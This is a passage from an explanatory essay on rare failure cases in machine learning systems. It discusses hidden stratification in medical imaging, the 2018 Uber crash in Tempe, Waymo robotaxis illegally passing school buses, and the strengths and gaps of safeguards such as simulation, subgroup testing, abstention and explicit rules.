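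If the steered copy gives a harmful answer 20% of the time, and the original is 100,000 times less likely to give each of those answers, the original's rate is about two in a million. A few hundred samples from the steered copy could be enough to estimate this rate, whereas sampling from the original would take millions. The technique estimates the risk of a given prompt, and Jones and colleagues' method requires such estimates before it can extrapolate to other prompts, so the two can be combined.

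### Hidden groups in medical images

Both methods require someone to define the failure first. In medical imaging, developers may not know which patients their system is failing, because the labels are too broad. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of the label "lung cancer", which covers both solid and subsolid tumours, although the two differ in appearance and clinical importance. The paper uses the term "hidden stratification" for uneven performance across groups that the labels don't distinguish. It reports performance differences of up to 20% on clinically important groups, and overall accuracy can hide these differences.

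The team describes three ways to look for hidden groups. In schema completion, experts add the missing labels to the test images so that developers can measure each group separately. In error auditing, people search the system's mistakes for patterns. In algorithmic measurement, a program clusters similar images without labels and compares the system's performance between clusters. Schema completion gives the clearest answer, but it takes the most expert time and finds only the groups that the experts think of. The simple clustering methods the team tried could also help identify the performance gaps.

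Clustering can miss some failures because programs usually group images by the network's internal representations of them. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) notes that training encourages networks to ignore irrelevant variation, such as differences between scanners. If a network does badly on images from one scanner, its representations may no longer contain the information needed to separate those images from the others. The paper adds that methods for detecting unusual inputs catch obvious outliers but can miss slight changes in how a hospital takes its images.

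Worst-group training needs to know or estimate the groups, but *Beyond Metadata* (2026) points out that hospital records often lack the details that would define the groups that matter. The paper attributes many hidden failures to shortcuts, such as marks left by a particular site or by the way patients receive care. For instance, a network meant to detect a collapsed lung could learn to look for the tube that doctors insert to treat it, and then miss patients who haven't been treated yet.

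These systems learn from examples, so a learned rule may well be overriding exceptions, but a gap in performance between groups doesn't prove it. Subsolid tumours may be harder for anyone to see, or the network may have memorised the training cases in a way that doesn't help with new ones, as networks did with the waterbirds on land. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to check the network's answers on the training images of subsolid tumours and compare its errors with radiologists' errors.

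### A pedestrian with a bicycle

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. Software was driving the car, with an operator behind the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent accident investigator, reconstructed the car's decisions in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

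The car's radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. It switched between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle". The software was designed to stop using an object's earlier positions to predict its path whenever the classification changed, and to treat any object labelled "other" as stationary. So it repeatedly predicted that she would stay where she was or travel along the next lane, while she walked steadily towards the car's path.

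Even a correct label might not have been enough for the software to predict that the pedestrian would cross. The software assigned detected objects typical goals, such as following a lane, but gave no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still predict that such a person would cross if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian and measured their movement. The NTSB concluded that "the system design did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

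The software detected an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, which was too late to stop. Uber had limited how hard the car could brake and how quickly braking could build up. Within those limits, the car needed roughly 42 metres to stop from its speed of about 45 mph, a distance it covered in 2.1 seconds. After detecting the emergency, the software suppressed braking for one second, a delay Uber had added to avoid violent reactions to false alarms. It then sounded an alert and began slowing the car gradually, because its design did not allow maximum braking merely to make an unavoidable crash less severe. The car was travelling at 39 mph just before it hit her.

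The NTSB named the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures among the contributing factors. The findings about the software point mainly to assumptions that engineers had built in about crosswalks, tracking and braking. A learned classifier may have caused the changing labels, but the car lost its earlier observations with each change because of how the system was designed.

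Uber's cars had travelled this route about 50,000 times. Even if they had never hit a pedestrian on those trips, the rule of three would only have given an upper limit of about one collision per 17,000 trips.

### Robotaxis and stopped school buses

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, and stay stopped until the signals end. In ordinary traffic it makes sense to pass a stationary vehicle when the way is clear, or to move out of a bus's way, but a school bus loading children is an exception to both habits.

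NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the form a manufacturer submits for a recall, contains Waymo's explanation for a series of violations by its cars. The cars had functions for keeping out of the way of priority vehicles such as buses. These functions had caused no such problem until a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. Afterwards, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and drove on to clear the way.

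The first known case was on 22 September. Waymo updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November and filed the recall in December. It reported 12 citations related to the fault and no collisions.

The behaviour looks like absorption, because a rule that is usually right overrode the exception. The recall report shows that two functions came into conflict after an update to a third, but it doesn't specify whether engineers wrote the priorities or a network learned them. It therefore doesn't establish that training absorbed the exception.

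That explanation also doesn't cover every violation. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that Atlanta's schools had counted nine violations since May 2025, and the August release can't have caused any that came before it. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, recorded more violations after the update, on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January.

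The January incident had a different immediate cause. According to NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the Waymo car stopped for the bus before any other vehicle did. It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human-driven vehicles also passed the bus. NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

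On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry covering 2,895 cars into whether the recall had fixed the fault. The Straits Times reported in *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) that most of the incidents under review had happened after Waymo finished the update, and that NHTSA had not yet determined their causes. The only cause known so far is the wrong answer in the January case. Waymo replied that it had improved its cars' behaviour and had received no citations since March.

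Waymo maintains that its cars are safer around school buses than human drivers. By January, the Austin school district had issued 24 violations to Waymo and more than 7,000 to vehicles overall. Police there pointed out that about 98% of people who received one violation did not receive a second. Neither comparison settles whether Waymo's cars are safer, because a fleet meets far more buses than one driver does, and a fair comparison needs the number of encounters. But the repeat violations do illustrate a risk of shared software, since a fault in one car can be present in thousands.

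### What each safeguard covers

| Safeguard | Covers | Can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted data collection | Cases that engineers know about and can find or stage | Cases nobody has thought of |
| Simulation | Many versions of a situation, including dangerous ones | Errors that the simulator leaves out |
| Subgroup testing | Groups that developers can identify | Groups without labels or with too few cases |
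| Abstention and human handover | Cases the system recognises as doubtful | Confident errors, and human mistakes |
| Explicit rules | Conditions that engineers have written down | Undetected conditions and unlisted exceptions |

Testing a known rare case becomes practical when developers collect examples of it deliberately. To show that the error rate on the rare lung condition is below 1%, they need to test about 300 examples and find no errors. A random sample would have to contain 300,000 scans to include that many, but a hospital could search its records for them. The two-weight model suggests that adding examples to the training data can also keep a network from absorbing the exception into the general rule.

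Self-driving car companies can stage rare cases or record them on the road. Uber's operators could tap a tablet to mark events of interest, such as a stopped school bus, according to the NTSB. In December 2025, Austin's school district lent Waymo seven buses for a four-hour data collection session with two cars. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, in School Transportation News, reports that Waymo cars illegally passed school buses two or three more times after the session. Waymo needed time to act on the data, so these violations don't show that the session was useless. But a session with seven buses in a car park can't reproduce every street, traffic condition and mistake by a remote assistant.

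Simulation can vary a situation far more cheaply and without injuring anyone. After the Tempe crash, Volvo, which had built the car, simulated 20 versions of the pedestrian's movement to test how its own emergency braking would have responded. The braking avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. However, Volvo assumed ideal sensors and a pedestrian who walked in a straight line at a constant speed. A simulator that gave Uber's software the correct label for every object would not have reproduced the failure that mattered, which was that the software kept changing its classification of the pedestrian.

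Subgroup testing runs the actual system on real cases, so it doesn't depend on a simulator. But developers have to know which groups to test. They can use error audits and clustering to find new groups, then collect enough cases to measure the system's performance on each one reliably.

Abstention, in which a system refers a case to a person when its uncertainty is high, doesn't require developers to list the rare cases in advance. It only works if the system's uncertainty is high when it is wrong. Suppose the X-ray program refers 80% of the rare cases to a radiologist, and also 2% of the ordinary scans. The radiologist then receives 80 rare cases and 1,998 ordinary ones, so about 96% of the referrals are ordinary scans that didn't need one. A higher uncertainty threshold would reduce the radiologist's workload but let more rare cases through. Over-refusal in chatbots comes from the same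 trade-off.

Handover also requires the person to have enough time, attention and information. In Tempe, the operator looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving, and the alert came 0.2 seconds before impact. The NTSB calls such inattention a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people stop watching a system that usually works. In Austin, the car was safely stopped when it sent its question, but the assistant still gave the wrong answer.

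Explicit rules can work without waiting for a person. Engineers could require a car to stay stopped while it detects a school bus's red lights, whatever a learned planner recommends. Waymo describes its remedy similarly, as a change that stops the car from giving clearing the way priority over staying stopped. Such a rule still relies on detecting the bus and its signals. In the January incident, the rule would not have helped if the car treated the assistant's "No" as proof that the signals were off.

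A separate safeguard is most useful when it doesn't share the main system's faults. If two systems each fail once in 1,000 cases, and their failures are independent, both will fail on the same case about once in a million. Volvo's emergency braking could have provided a second check in Tempe, but Uber had set it to switch off whenever Uber's software was controlling the car. The two companies regarded the systems as incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes couldn't prioritize conflicting commands. Uber later let Volvo's braking operate alongside its software.

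Critics of explicit rules can object that these rules have unlisted exceptions too. "Keep out of a bus's way" is sensible unless the bus is loading children, and "pedestrians cross at crosswalks" is often but not always true. Even "stop when uncertain" can cause trouble. During a power failure in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped and blocked traffic because the traffic lights were out (Lung and Carlson, 2026, *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?*). Engineers could add a rule for dark traffic lights and another for a fire engine that needs to get past the stopped cars, but the list would keep growing.

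The objection is strong against relying on rules alone, but weaker against using a few rules for cases where the right action is clear and a mistake could be deadly, such as a school bus with its lights flashing. Engineers can read a written rule and test it directly, and when it fails they can often find the missing condition. But each new rule can conflict with an existing one, as Waymo's priorities did, so engineers also have to test the rules together after every change to the software.
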